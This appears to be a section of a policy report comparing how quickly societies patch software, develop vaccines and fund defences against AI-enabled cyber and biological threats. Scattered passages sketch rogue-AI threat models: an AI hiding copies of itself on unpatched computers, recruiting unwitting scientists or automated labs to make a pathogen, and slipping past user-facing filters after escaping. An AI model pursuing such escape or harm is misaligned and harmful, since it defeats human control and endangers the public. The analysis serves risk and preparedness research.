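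The value of those months depends on how quickly people patch. Suppose a powerful closed model appears, and software makers release patches that same day for all the flaws it can find. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months, one eighth are still exposed after six months. The last column of the table instead assumes that owners never patch 20% of the systems, perhaps because the maker has stopped supporting them, and patch the rest at the same rate.

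| Months since the patches | Still exposed if every owner patches eventually | Still exposed if 20% are never patched |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 3% | 22.5% |

In the simpler case, shortening the buffer from 10 months to 4 leaves eight times as many systems exposed when the capability becomes widely available. If some systems never get a patch, a longer buffer helps less, and their owners have to replace or disconnect them.

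Owners also have to wait for patches to be made. If researchers and makers need three months to find and repair the flaws, a six-month buffer leaves owners only three months to install the patches. About 35% of systems would still be exposed when the buffer ended, even if every owner patched eventually.

### What defenders did with their head start

Anthropic gave some companies early access to Mythos so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used it to find and patch flaws. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, suggest that a few weeks' lead may have been enough for such defenders.

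OpenAI offered something similar in August, days after its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. AI models had been refusing requests from many defenders, because looking for a flaw to repair resembles looking for one to attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI therefore gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of an existing model, and expanded Daybreak, its programme of security tools.

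AI can also catch flaws before software is released. Murphy and Stone mention a flaw that Google's AI found in SQLite, a widely used database program, after human reviewers had missed it. The developers fixed it before releasing the affected version, so users were never exposed and didn't have to install a patch.

Finding a flaw in software that people already use is less helpful if nobody has time to repair it. The Center for Internet Security says reports of flaws are arriving faster than maintainers can deal with them. Some programmes that received such reports have closed because of the backlog, including one for cURL, a common tool for transferring data. Better AI might clear the backlog by also writing and testing the patches, but that wouldn't shorten the 43 days that organisations take to finish patching.

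A count of repaired flaws doesn't show how many computers are safer, and the latest attacks suggest that many are not. The NCSC has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some of these attacks broke into organisations' systems or put services out of action. The attackers combine software meant for testing a company's security with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models.

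UA.News' *Британський кіберцентр заявив про різке зростання ШІ-атак* explains that these attackers looked for systems that anyone could reach from the internet, then tried lists of weak passwords. A patch wouldn't have fixed most of the weaknesses they used. A weakness that had gone unnoticed for years could now be found within minutes. Mozilla's early access to Mythos doesn't help a company with a guessable password, but the company could have changed the password at any time without AI.

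### The American government's response to Mythos

Companies with early access to Mythos warned that it could undermine the security of essential American infrastructure. Officials in the Trump administration became interested in controlling such models. Some suggested a licensing system, which Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared to the trials new drugs must pass. After opposition from people aligned with Silicon Valley, the White House settled for a much milder executive order in early June 2026, which began a voluntary process in which developers share models with the government before release.

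Less than two weeks later, the administration went much further and restricted both Mythos and OpenAI's latest model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe the Mythos restriction as a worldwide ban, while the Forecasting Research Institute described it as a suspension for foreign nationals. Anthropic objected that many openly available models had the same vulnerability that led to the decision.

The restrictions lasted from 12 June to the end of the month, less than three weeks. At the rate in the worked example, owners would patch only about a fifth of their vulnerable systems in that time. Banning a model that helps find flaws can also slow repairs, unless defenders keep their access. Even before the ban, the White House had reportedly stalled a plan to give Mythos to more firms, partly because computing power was scarce.

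### Why some organisations patch late

The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, but few are close to doing so. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release. In the same survey, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

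Some systems are hard to patch. Energy companies still depend on machinery that was not designed to connect to the internet, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Engineers may have to stop the machinery to install an update, and the manufacturer may no longer produce updates. If a small organisation also has no dedicated security staff, the patch has to wait until somebody has time for it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames years of buying "tech on the cheap".

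Neglecting security could also be a reasonable gamble. Murphy and Stone argue that the need for human labour has limited the number of attacks, since vulnerable companies have far outnumbered skilled criminals. Many people who could attack a company can earn a comfortable living writing software instead, and those who turn to crime risk arrest. A small firm with nothing very valuable could expect criminals to leave it alone. If they did attack, its customers would suffer much of the harm from any leaked data.

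AI makes it riskier for small firms to rely on obscurity. Suppose breaking into one takes $5,000 worth of a criminal's time and has a 10% chance of yielding $20,000. The expected return is $2,000, which is less than the cost, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the cost to a few hundred dollars, as AISI's tests suggest it might, the same attack becomes profitable on average and the firm's obscurity no longer protects it.

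A rogue AI might not need to make a profit, and the threat of prison would not deter it. It could use a neglected computer to run or hide a copy of itself, so poorly protected firms could be useful to it even if they have nothing a thief would want.

In 2025 the NCSC forecast a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-assisted threats and a large number that fall behind. That divide seems to be emerging. A software company with its own security researchers can use a new model to repair its products within weeks, while a local water company may still be installing last year's patches. If the two depend on each other's services, repairing its own products quickly doesn't fully protect the software company.

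### What this says about irreversible actions

Cyberattacks are easier to defend against than most of the dangers in this debate. Defenders can test a patch without putting lives at risk and undo it if it fails, and companies can usually restore damaged files from a backup. If defenders can't keep up in cybersecurity, it is hard to expect them to do better against a pathogen. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure all need long lead times.

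The sceptics can reply that organisations patch slowly because the consequences of delay are usually tolerable. A company that loses some data after a late patch will probably survive, so its managers spend the money on something else. They might act much faster if delay were likely to cause mass death. We can't tell from the patching record, because it comes almost entirely from threats that people could survive.

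The evidence from real attacks involves human attackers, and the simulated attacks measure what a model can do when told to attack. Neither shows how often an AI would choose to attack, or how well it could hide from people looking for it.

Some irreversible actions begin with an ordinary break-in, and the figures are more directly useful for these. Patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it, so if a rogue AI has copied itself onto other computers through the flaw, the copies will keep running. Similarly, no one can make a stolen model secret again once other people have downloaded it.

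Protecting seven eighths of vulnerable systems prevents a large part of the damage from ordinary crime, but the remaining eighth may be plenty for an AI that needs only one computer to hide on. If 1,000 systems are vulnerable and owners patch half of the remainder every two months, 125 are still exposed after six months, and one after about 20 months. Those 20 months are nearly three times the longest open-weight delay in AISI's July estimate.

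## How long does it take to build defences against a pandemic?

An outbreak grows while people prepare, because each infected person can infect others, whereas a flaw in a program doesn't grow while its owners put off installing the patch. This is the main reason a pandemic does so badly on the four tests for actions that might outpace a response.

Suppose 100 people catch a new virus and infections double every three days, roughly as fast as COVID-19 deaths were rising in several European countries in March 2020. After 60 days, infections will have doubled 20 times, to about 105 million. Someone who raises the alarm after 30 days does so when there have been only about 102,000, a thousandth as many. Each week of delay multiplies the number of infections by about five.

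No outbreak can grow this fast for long. The same calculation would give more infections than there are people in the world before day 80. Real outbreaks slow because people who recover are often immune, and because families and colleagues share contacts, so many of the people an infected person meets have already caught the virus. People also stay at home when they see others dying, and officials isolate patients or close schools. The 105 million is therefore an upper bound for an outbreak that starts at this size and speed.

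In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the biologist Kevin Esvelt said that the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of scientists first sequencing it. A vaccine that took 100 days would have come too late for those hundreds of millions of people. Esvelt added that a deliberate release could begin in many places at once and spread even faster. The comparison may exaggerate how fast a deadlier virus would spread, since omicron was mild enough for many governments to leave shops and schools open.

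### From genome to vaccine

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. On 2 December, 326 days later, Britain became the first country to authorise a vaccine that had completed a large trial. Design took very little of that time. The American company Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within two days of seeing the genome and injected its first volunteer in March. Trials and manufacturing took most of the rest, and nearly another year passed before half the world's people had received a dose.

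Governments and drug companies have since tried to shorten this. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, describes one plan in *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security*. The plan is to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a disease being declared a global health emergency. The 100 days exclude the time before the declaration, when an outbreak may be growing unnoticed.

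If the world had met the 100-day target in 2020, a vaccine would have been ready around 9 May. Countries had recorded fewer than 300,000 deaths by then, compared with about 1.5 million by 2 December. A 100-day vaccine could therefore save many lives even if it came too late to stop a virus spreading worldwide, particularly if other measures had slowed the spread.

The world isn't ready to do this. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report*, published in January 2026, called the target "not yet achievable in many areas". The United States had closed a programme for new vaccines and a group of research centres for antiviral drugs, and Britain, Germany and France had also cut their funding. The Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* found that most candidate products were stuck at Phase 1, the first small safety trials in people. The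 Secretariat is a temporary body whose mandate ends in March 2027.

In May 2026, health authorities declared an emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The virus causes a form of Ebola for which there was no approved vaccine or treatment. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that the international declaration came 12 days after the World Health Organization first heard of cases, compared with 138 days in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. CEPI signed its first vaccine contracts within two weeks, and researchers gave the first Phase 1 doses 80 days after the first reported case. But by day 100 the outbreak was still growing, and no vaccine had begun the larger trials that test whether it prevents disease.

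One of those trials began in October with a vaccine licensed for a related virus. The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo joined it on 30 November, more than six months after the declaration. By then the country had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* reports that results are expected in early 2027.

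This epidemic grew much more slowly than the one in the example. If there were 100 cases at the declaration, a rise to 12,100 by the end of November means a doubling about every four weeks. Even so, the virus spread too fast for the fastest vaccine effort yet against an Ebola outbreak to keep up.

### Defences that have to exist already

Vaccines, treatments and contact tracing respond to a disease that somebody has found. Other defences work from the first day, but only if people have built them beforehand. The build times in the table are rough judgements, except the one for the COVID-19 vaccine.

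| Defence | Time to build | Coverage in 2026 | What delays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 326 days for COVID-19, with a target of 100 | Good for some known diseases, none for an unknown one | Large trials, manufacturing, unsteady funding |
| Treatments | Months if an existing drug works, otherwise years | Few candidates have got beyond early trials | Falling investment, and no market between outbreaks |
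| Contact tracing | Days or weeks where trained staff exist | Uneven, and easily overwhelmed | Too few staff, remote areas, distrust |
| Stockpiled protective equipment | Months or years | Some hospitals and national stores, few other essential workers | Cost, expiry dates, competing budgets |
| Cleaner indoor air | Years, because workers must refit buildings one by one | Mostly hospitals and laboratories | Owners pay for it, while the benefit goes to everyone |
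| Early-warning sequencing | A year or more for a useful network | A limited number of sites | Cost, and the difficulty of spotting an unfamiliar threat in the data |
| Screening of DNA orders | Weeks for one supplier, years for a worldwide rule | Many large suppliers, but not all | Weak legal requirements, and the cost to suppliers |

The Ebola outbreak in Congo shows that a response can fail even when people know what to do. Associated Press' *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026) reports that six months into the outbreak, doctors were still finding new cases among people nobody had been monitoring as contacts, and most of the dead had never reached a treatment centre. Contact tracing works best when there are few cases, so it has to start early.

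Protective equipment is useful against almost any airborne disease, but a country can't buy enough of it once every other country is trying to buy it too. In March 2020, American officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion respirator masks in a year, and the national stockpile held roughly 1% of that. Disposable masks also expire, whereas reusable respirators with replaceable filters last for many years. A government could therefore give one to every nurse, lorry driver and power-station worker before a pandemic starts.

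Early-warning sequencing means reading all the genetic material in a sample, such as a city's sewage, and looking for anything growing exponentially. Most sewage monitoring covers only known diseases. DNA screening works earlier still, when laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. The supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

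### How much a partial defence is worth

A defence already in place doesn't need to be perfect. If each round of infection in the earlier example takes five days, there are 12 rounds in 60 days, and doubling every three days means that each person infects about 3.2 others. The table shows what happens when masks and clean air prevent some of those infections from the start.

| Transmission prevented | People each person infects | New infections in the round ending on day 60 |
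|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 105 million |
| 25% | 2.4 | 3.3 million |
| 50% | 1.6 | 25,600 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 6 |

Halving transmission removes one doubling from each of the 12 rounds, leaving 8 of the original 20. If people halve transmission only from day 30, the last round brings about 1.6 million new infections, 64 times as many as if they had halved it from the start.

These figures ignore immunity and changes in behaviour. Preventing half of all transmission would be hard, since people also infect each other at home. But as in Buterin's calculation, the measures only have to bring the average below one new infection per infected person. If masks and clean air stopped seven eighths of transmission, this virus would die out, whereas in the cybersecurity example, an AI that needed only one computer to hide on could use the eighth of systems that nobody had patched.

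### Esvelt's strategy

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) proposed a strategy that relies largely on defences of this kind. Esvelt forecast that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information they needed to start a pandemic on their own. He argued that society should delay the development and misuse of pandemic agents while it builds systems that reliably detect threats and prevent nearly all infections.

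He suggested delaying the danger through a treaty against testing whether viruses could cause pandemics, legal liability for laboratories that cause disasters, and universal DNA screening. Detection would rely on sequencing that can find any spreading organism, including a slow one that infects millions before anyone falls ill. For defence, every essential worker would get reliable protective equipment, and buildings would have lamps that kill airborne germs. The aim was to keep food, water, power and policing going while the outbreak died out, with or without a vaccine.

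Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, including Esvelt, developed the plan further in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023). Besides rapid medical research, they wanted protective equipment that people could trust to block transmission, and buildings with germicidal light and good ventilation.

Governments and researchers have carried out parts of this. SecureDNA, a foundation Esvelt co-founded, offers suppliers free screening software. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders, but in May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the policy. The same order restricted federal funding for research that could make pathogens more dangerous. SecureBio, which Esvelt also co-founded, looks for unfamiliar threats in sewage from American sites. In 2023 engineers published an American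 standard for controlling infectious particles in indoor air, but it is voluntary.

There is still no treaty of the kind he wanted. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, which deals mainly with preparation and fair access to medicines, and in January 2026 they were still negotiating its rules on sharing pathogen samples. The "defend" part has probably progressed least, although it relies on fairly simple technology. Funding for preparation tends to come after a disaster and then dwindle.

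### Can AI help a beginner make a dangerous virus?

The best experiment on this question found that AI had little effect. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that modelled virus production with a harmless virus. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off.

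The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. People with AI did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through each one before they stopped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often made mistakes that beginners couldn't recognise. In the one task where the researchers checked, people who used AI more didn't do noticeably better.

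The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI making success less likely) to 2.62. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

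Anthropic nevertheless takes precautions as if its models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Its first threshold, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons of this kind that are capable of catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, covers models that can replace the few world-leading experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic (2026) treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached the first threshold but not the second.

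These findings are compatible, partly because the trial used models more than a year older than Opus 5.5. A company can also reasonably add safeguards because it can't rule out a danger, even if a trial of the same model finds no clear sign of it. Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the trial, and Anthropic had already taken similar precautions with it. *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025) explains that the company couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help ordinary people make such weapons.

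The tests also measure different things. Hong and colleagues watched beginners do hands-on work, while Anthropic relies mostly on expert judgement and on computer-based tests of planning and knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model about as capable as Opus 5.5 in this area, states that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1. Expert judgements can also differ widely. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero.

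Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because the model struggled to come up with original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research after relying on summaries of papers, and made scientific errors that users without the right expertise missed. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the same judgement about Mythos 5.1, pointed out how much that judgement depended on evaluations run by people. Such evaluations are slow to repeat for every new model.

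### What this means for a rogue AI

The trial measured how well an AI can pass on its knowledge to someone who doesn't know what to ask and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Instead of teaching a beginner, a rogue AI might hire experienced scientists who didn't know what they were working on, or use an automated laboratory, and it could keep trying for longer than eight weeks. The low success rates therefore don't set an upper limit on what such an AI could achieve.

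But if the AI could recruit only beginners for the laboratory work, it would face many of the problems the participants had. A strong score on a biology test doesn't show that it could find skilled helpers, obtain materials and correct mistakes in a laboratory it couldn't see.

CB-2 concerns scientific judgement, so it is more relevant than CB-1 to an AI that plans for itself. It may also matter more for pandemics. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt said that scientists didn't then know of any virus that would start a new pandemic if someone released it. If that is still true, an AI would have to discover or design one, which is much harder than following published work. But Anthropic's thresholds describe people using a model, so a model that falls short of CB-2 wouldn't necessarily fail when acting alone. The filters that block dangerous questions from users also may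 not restrain a model that has escaped.

AI also helps defenders design vaccines, look for new uses for existing drugs and monitor outbreaks. In an exercise for Anthropic, small teams of biologists and AI specialists used Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of the general biologists, and seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model. However, the exercise had no comparison group working without the model, and nobody had to carry out the plans.

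Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days in 2020, so faster design alone wouldn't shorten the wait for a vaccine much. AI would have to speed up trials, manufacturing or distribution to make a large difference, and trials would still take time because researchers have to see whether vaccinated volunteers stay healthy.

### Does biology favour the attacker?

Esvelt told Asterisk that if many people learned to start pandemics, everyone else could do little about it. A virus copies itself without further effort from the attacker, while defenders have to find, test and deliver a countermeasure to billions of people. An attacker could also release a second virus, and a vaccine against the first may not work against it.

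Society has contained dangerous outbreaks without vaccines. The SARS epidemic of 2003 ended within months, after about 8,000 cases, because health workers isolated patients and traced their contacts. New Zealand eliminated COVID-19 in 2020 and kept it largely under control until well into 2021. Masks and clean air work against many different viruses, so they would still help if a second virus were released.

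These successes depended on favourable conditions. People with SARS were most infectious when they were visibly ill, and New Zealand is an island country that closed its borders after seeing what had happened elsewhere. A virus that spread before symptoms appeared, or that started in dozens of cities at once, would remove those advantages. A rogue AI might choose such a virus, although it would have to be able to make one.

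Both claims can be right about different societies. Most countries today depend on vaccines that arrive after the worst of an outbreak's growth, so an attacker probably has the advantage against them. A country with respirators for essential workers, clean air in public buildings and sequencing that detected an outbreak in its first few weeks would have a much better chance of containing a release, but no country has yet built all of this.

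Adler expected other developers to match Opus 4's abilities within months of its release, and he warned in May 2025 that some of the resulting models could be open-weight. The United States and several European governments cut their pandemic research budgets that year.

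## Why does spending on defence come late?

Governments were cutting pandemic research only five years after COVID-19 appeared. By the end of 2024 the pandemic had cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output, according to *Closing the Deal* (2025), a report by the High Level Independent Panel that advises the G20 group of large economies. The panel puts the average cost of future pandemics at more than $700 billion a year, though losses would be far lower in most years and far higher in a few. In 2021 the panel asked for $15 billion a year in international funding to reduce the danger, about 2% of the expected loss, and governments have provided far less.

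People who know about a danger may still delay paying for a defence because most of the benefit would go to others, or because a successful defence has few visible results.

### Most of the loss falls on somebody else

A country that detects an outbreak early protects its neighbours, whether or not they helped to pay. Economists call such protection a *public good*, and each country has some reason to wait for others to provide it. A country with 1% of the world's economy might bear roughly 1% of the cost of pandemics, so a finance minister who considers only that country will ignore about 99% of a defence's value.

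Rich countries depend on outbreak detection in places that can't afford it. In 2022, spending on pandemic preparedness and response was about $122 per person in high-income countries and $3.50 in low-income ones, where 78% of the money came from abroad.

Reporting an outbreak can also hurt the country that reports it. When South African scientists announced the omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. Such bans give the next country that finds something alarming a reason to wait until it is certain, and waiting gives everyone else less warning. The G20 High Level Independent Panel wants development banks and charities to compensate countries that report quickly.

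Companies have a similar problem. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, devised a model of how much a company should spend on security, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains it for managers. An attack succeeds with probability v and costs the company L, so the expected loss is v × L. If the company spends a further z dollars, the probability falls to S(z, v). Each extra dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before, and no amount of money brings it to zero. The company wants to minimise the remaining expected loss plus the spending:

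S(z, v) × L + z

A company should keep spending until another dollar would save only a dollar. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad classes of S, the best amount is never more than v × L ÷ e (e ≈ 2.718), or about 37% of the company's expected loss. Mathematicians have since extended the result to many other cases.

The 37% limit doesn't hold in every case. Suppose a company expects to lose $100 million, and a $60 million wall would remove the danger completely but would be useless if half finished. The company should spend the whole $60 million. The limit depends on partial defences being worth something, with the first dollars spent reducing the expected loss the most.

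### A $100 billion loss

Suppose an attack on a power company has a 10% chance of succeeding and would cost society $100 billion if it did. The company would bear only $1 billion of that, perhaps because its owners have no more to lose. Suppose also that spending $10 million on security would cut the chance of success to 5%, and spending $90 million would cut it to 1%, so that S = v ÷ (1 + z/10), with z in millions of dollars. The table compares what is best for the company with what is best for society.

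| | Counting only the company's loss | Counting society's whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss before spending | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 37% limit | $37 million | $3.7 billion |
| Best amount to spend | $22 million | $306 million |
| Chance of a successful attack afterwards | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| Society's expected loss afterwards | $3.2 billion | $316 million |

If the company spent another $285 million, society's expected loss would fall by about $2.8 billion. But the company's expected loss would fall by only $28 million, so its managers have no financial reason to spend the money, even if they fully understand the danger. This leaves society with ten times the risk it would choose.

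The best amount to spend on defence also doesn't always rise with the chance of an attack. Some very vulnerable systems are so expensive to protect that a company does better to spend on moderately vulnerable ones. This may be partly why old industrial machinery stays exposed.

The model assumes that managers know the probability and the loss, and that attackers don't adapt to the defences. A rogue AI that searched for poorly protected companies would raise v for the companies that had spent least. The calculation also treats the loss as a sum of money, which makes sense for a blackout that people can repair but not for extinction.

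### A prevented disaster leaves little to see

If the power company spends $22 million and no successful attack follows, the finance director can't tell whether the money did any good. That outcome had a 90% chance without the spending and about a 97% chance with it. Even a long quiet period is weak evidence that the spending helped, and a director who needs to save money may conclude that the threat was exaggerated. People still argue about whether repairing computers before the year 2000 averted a disaster.

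University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), which describes new work by Gordon, Loeb and their colleague Lei Zhou, lists these invisible savings among the obstacles to good budgeting. Another obstacle is that the person responsible for security often doesn't control the budget and has to ask a finance chief, who may be weighing the request against a new factory or product whose return is much easier to measure.

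An attack provides the missing evidence, which helps to explain why the companies that Murphy and Stone describe spend much more only after one.

### Budgets follow the last crisis

In 2017 the World Bank described the world's approach to pandemics as "panic and neglect", and Think Global Health's *Avoiding Health Spending Panic and Neglect* applies the phrase to COVID-19 as well. Aid figures fit the description. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2023) tracked aid to low- and middle-income countries, and CSIS's *The CommonHealth Live! on Financing Global Health in 2025* and Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) report later totals for all health aid.

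| Period | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $0.18 billion | International funding for epidemic preparedness and response |
| 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic | $1.01 billion | The same |
| 2017 | $0.48 billion | The same |
| 2020 and 2021 together | $1.8 billion | Aid for pandemic preparedness, such as plans and laboratory training |
| 2020 and 2021 together | $37.8 billion | Health aid specifically for the COVID-19 response |
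| 2021 | About $80 billion | All health aid, including the COVID-19 response |
| 2025 | $39.1 billion | All health aid (preliminary) |

The first three figures come from earlier research that used a different method, so they aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. None of the figures includes governments' domestic spending on preparedness. Still, funding for preparedness and response rose more than fivefold between 2013 and 2015, then fell by more than half within two years. During COVID-19, donors spent 21 times as much on the response as on preparedness.

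*Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* puts preparedness aid in 2020 and 2021 at 12.2% of the G20 panel's target. This comparison is generous because it sets two years of aid against one year's target of $15 billion. Aid was about 6% of the target for both years.

Funding has since fallen. Health aid had returned to its earlier level of about $50 billion a year, but it fell by more than a fifth in 2025, and forecasters expect it to fall further, to $36.2 billion in 2030. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) reports that the United States, long the leading funder of global health security, has largely withdrawn from cooperation on global health. That withdrawal is only part of the cause. Cullinan's *Geopolitical Risk is Undermining Global Pandemic Preparedness* (2026) notes that investment in research on pandemic tests, treatments and vaccines was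 already falling in 2024.

### Infrastructure and AI

The evidence on infrastructure is thinner. Murphy and Stone cite a projection that the world would spend $213 billion on cyberdefence in 2025. That figure includes spending by banks, shops and technology companies, so it doesn't show whether water or power companies spend enough. CISA, the American agency that helps protect infrastructure, had a budget of about $3 billion in 2024, which also paid for defending government networks. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting that budget by nearly $500 million, months after officials had disclosed that Chinese hackers were inside American telephone networks. The White House cited the agency's past work on misinformation, so the proposal wasn't simply a result of officials forgetting the threat.

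*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) argues that far more money goes into making AI more capable than into making it safe, but gives no figures. In 2025, Microsoft expected to spend about $80 billion in one financial year on data centres for AI. That is roughly 900 times the annual budget of Britain's AISI, one of the largest government bodies that test AI for dangers, which had about £66 million a year. The ratio overstates the imbalance, since the data centres also run defensive software, AISI has access to government computers on top of its budget, and companies, charities and other governments also pay for safety work.

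The largest pledge is from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", without saying how it would divide the money or when it would spend it. Even a small share could fund AISI for decades.

### Rules and institutions take years

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024, though most of its duties had yet to take effect. ChatGPT appeared halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models that the first draft hadn't covered. A country that started legislating after seeing a dangerous capability might finish several model generations too late.

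Building an institution can be slow even when governments agree to it. The G20 panel's 2021 proposals led to the Pandemic Fund, which opened at the World Bank a year later and had supported 47 projects by late 2025. The panel had hoped the fund would raise $10 billion a year, but it has always raised far less. An independent scientific panel, proposed at the same time, still didn't exist four years later.

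Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should build their capacity to regulate AI before they know which rules they need. Governments could hire experts, require companies to report on their models, protect whistleblowers, and write legal definitions that officials can update without a new law. Winter and Bullock expect this to cost AI companies little. They don't measure how long such capacity takes to build, so they rely on examples like the AI Act.

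### Can anyone measure preparedness?

A government might spend earlier if it could see how badly prepared it was. The Independent Panel's *Improving Monitoring of Pandemic Risk, Prevention, Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2026), which presents a February survey, describes the monitoring of pandemic preparedness as fragmented and underfunded. Countries mostly report on themselves or take part voluntarily. They have few incentives to do what the monitors recommend, and little money follows when a review finds a weakness.

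Many companies evidently tolerate security that they know is inadequate. Murphy and Stone cite an industry survey in which fewer than half of companies believed they were avoiding major incidents.

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* proposes a way to measure how ready a country is for advanced AI, with indicators in three groups:

- *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services or poor public health.
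- *Coping capacity* covers what a country could use immediately after a shock, such as medical stockpiles and cybersecurity staff.
- *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists or screening DNA orders.

In a trial on Australia, the researchers found room for improvement in stockpiles, DNA screening and the government's own cybersecurity. They didn't give the country an overall score. Without an agreed standard or results from other countries, they couldn't say whether Australia was ready enough. They also couldn't find a detailed enough cybersecurity index, and much of the available data was out of date.

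For biological risks they relied partly on the Global Health Security Index, which ranked the United States as the best-prepared country in 2019. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. Think Global Health reports that traditional measures of preparedness, such as healthcare capacity, were not meaningfully linked to how countries fared in the pandemic, but trust in government was. If the same is true of AI, a country could raise its preparedness score without becoming much safer.

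The framework also describes a country at a single moment. It would be more useful for the timing question if it measured speed too, such as how many days a hospital takes to patch a flaw or how many months a government takes to release emergency funds.

### Reasons to expect faster spending

Governments can spend quickly after a shock. In July 2020 the US government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a vaccine that hadn't yet begun its large trial. With a buyer waiting, Pfizer could make doses while the trial was running. But even with almost unlimited money, the first vaccine took 326 days. Funding a defence late removes only the delay caused by a lack of money.

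Governments also pay for some defences long before they need them. NATO members have agreed to spend 5% of their national income on defence and security, mostly to deter a war that may never happen. Armies have permanent ministries, regular suppliers and an enemy that voters can picture. The G20 panel suggests that richer countries make use of this by spending 0.5–1% of their security and defence budgets on biological security.

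AI could make defence cheaper. Nouri points out that banks already use AI to flag suspicious payments within milliseconds, and he wants similar tools for power grids and DNA suppliers. Suppose AI made each dollar of the power company's security spending ten times as effective. The company would then spend $9 million instead of $22 million, and the chance of a successful attack would fall from 3.2% to 1%. But the best amount for society as a whole would be $99 million, which would bring the chance down to 0.1%. The company would still leave ten times the risk that society would choose, because cheaper tools give it no more reason to consider other people's losses.

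Early spending can also go to the wrong threat. In 1976 American officials feared a new swine flu and vaccinated more than 40 million people within a few months. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the vaccinations after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis. A government unsure which threat will arrive first can start with defences that work against many, such as clean air and trained staff, and with the parts of specific defences that take longest to build.

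### Did the warnings of 2026 change budgets?

There were several warnings short of catastrophe during the year, including Mythos in the spring, an Ebola epidemic that began in May and the rogue-agent incidents in July. The fastest responses were changes in access and rules, such as the White House's voluntary process for sharing models and OpenAI's less restricted model for vetted defenders. These measures may be useful, but none required a legislature to vote for new money.

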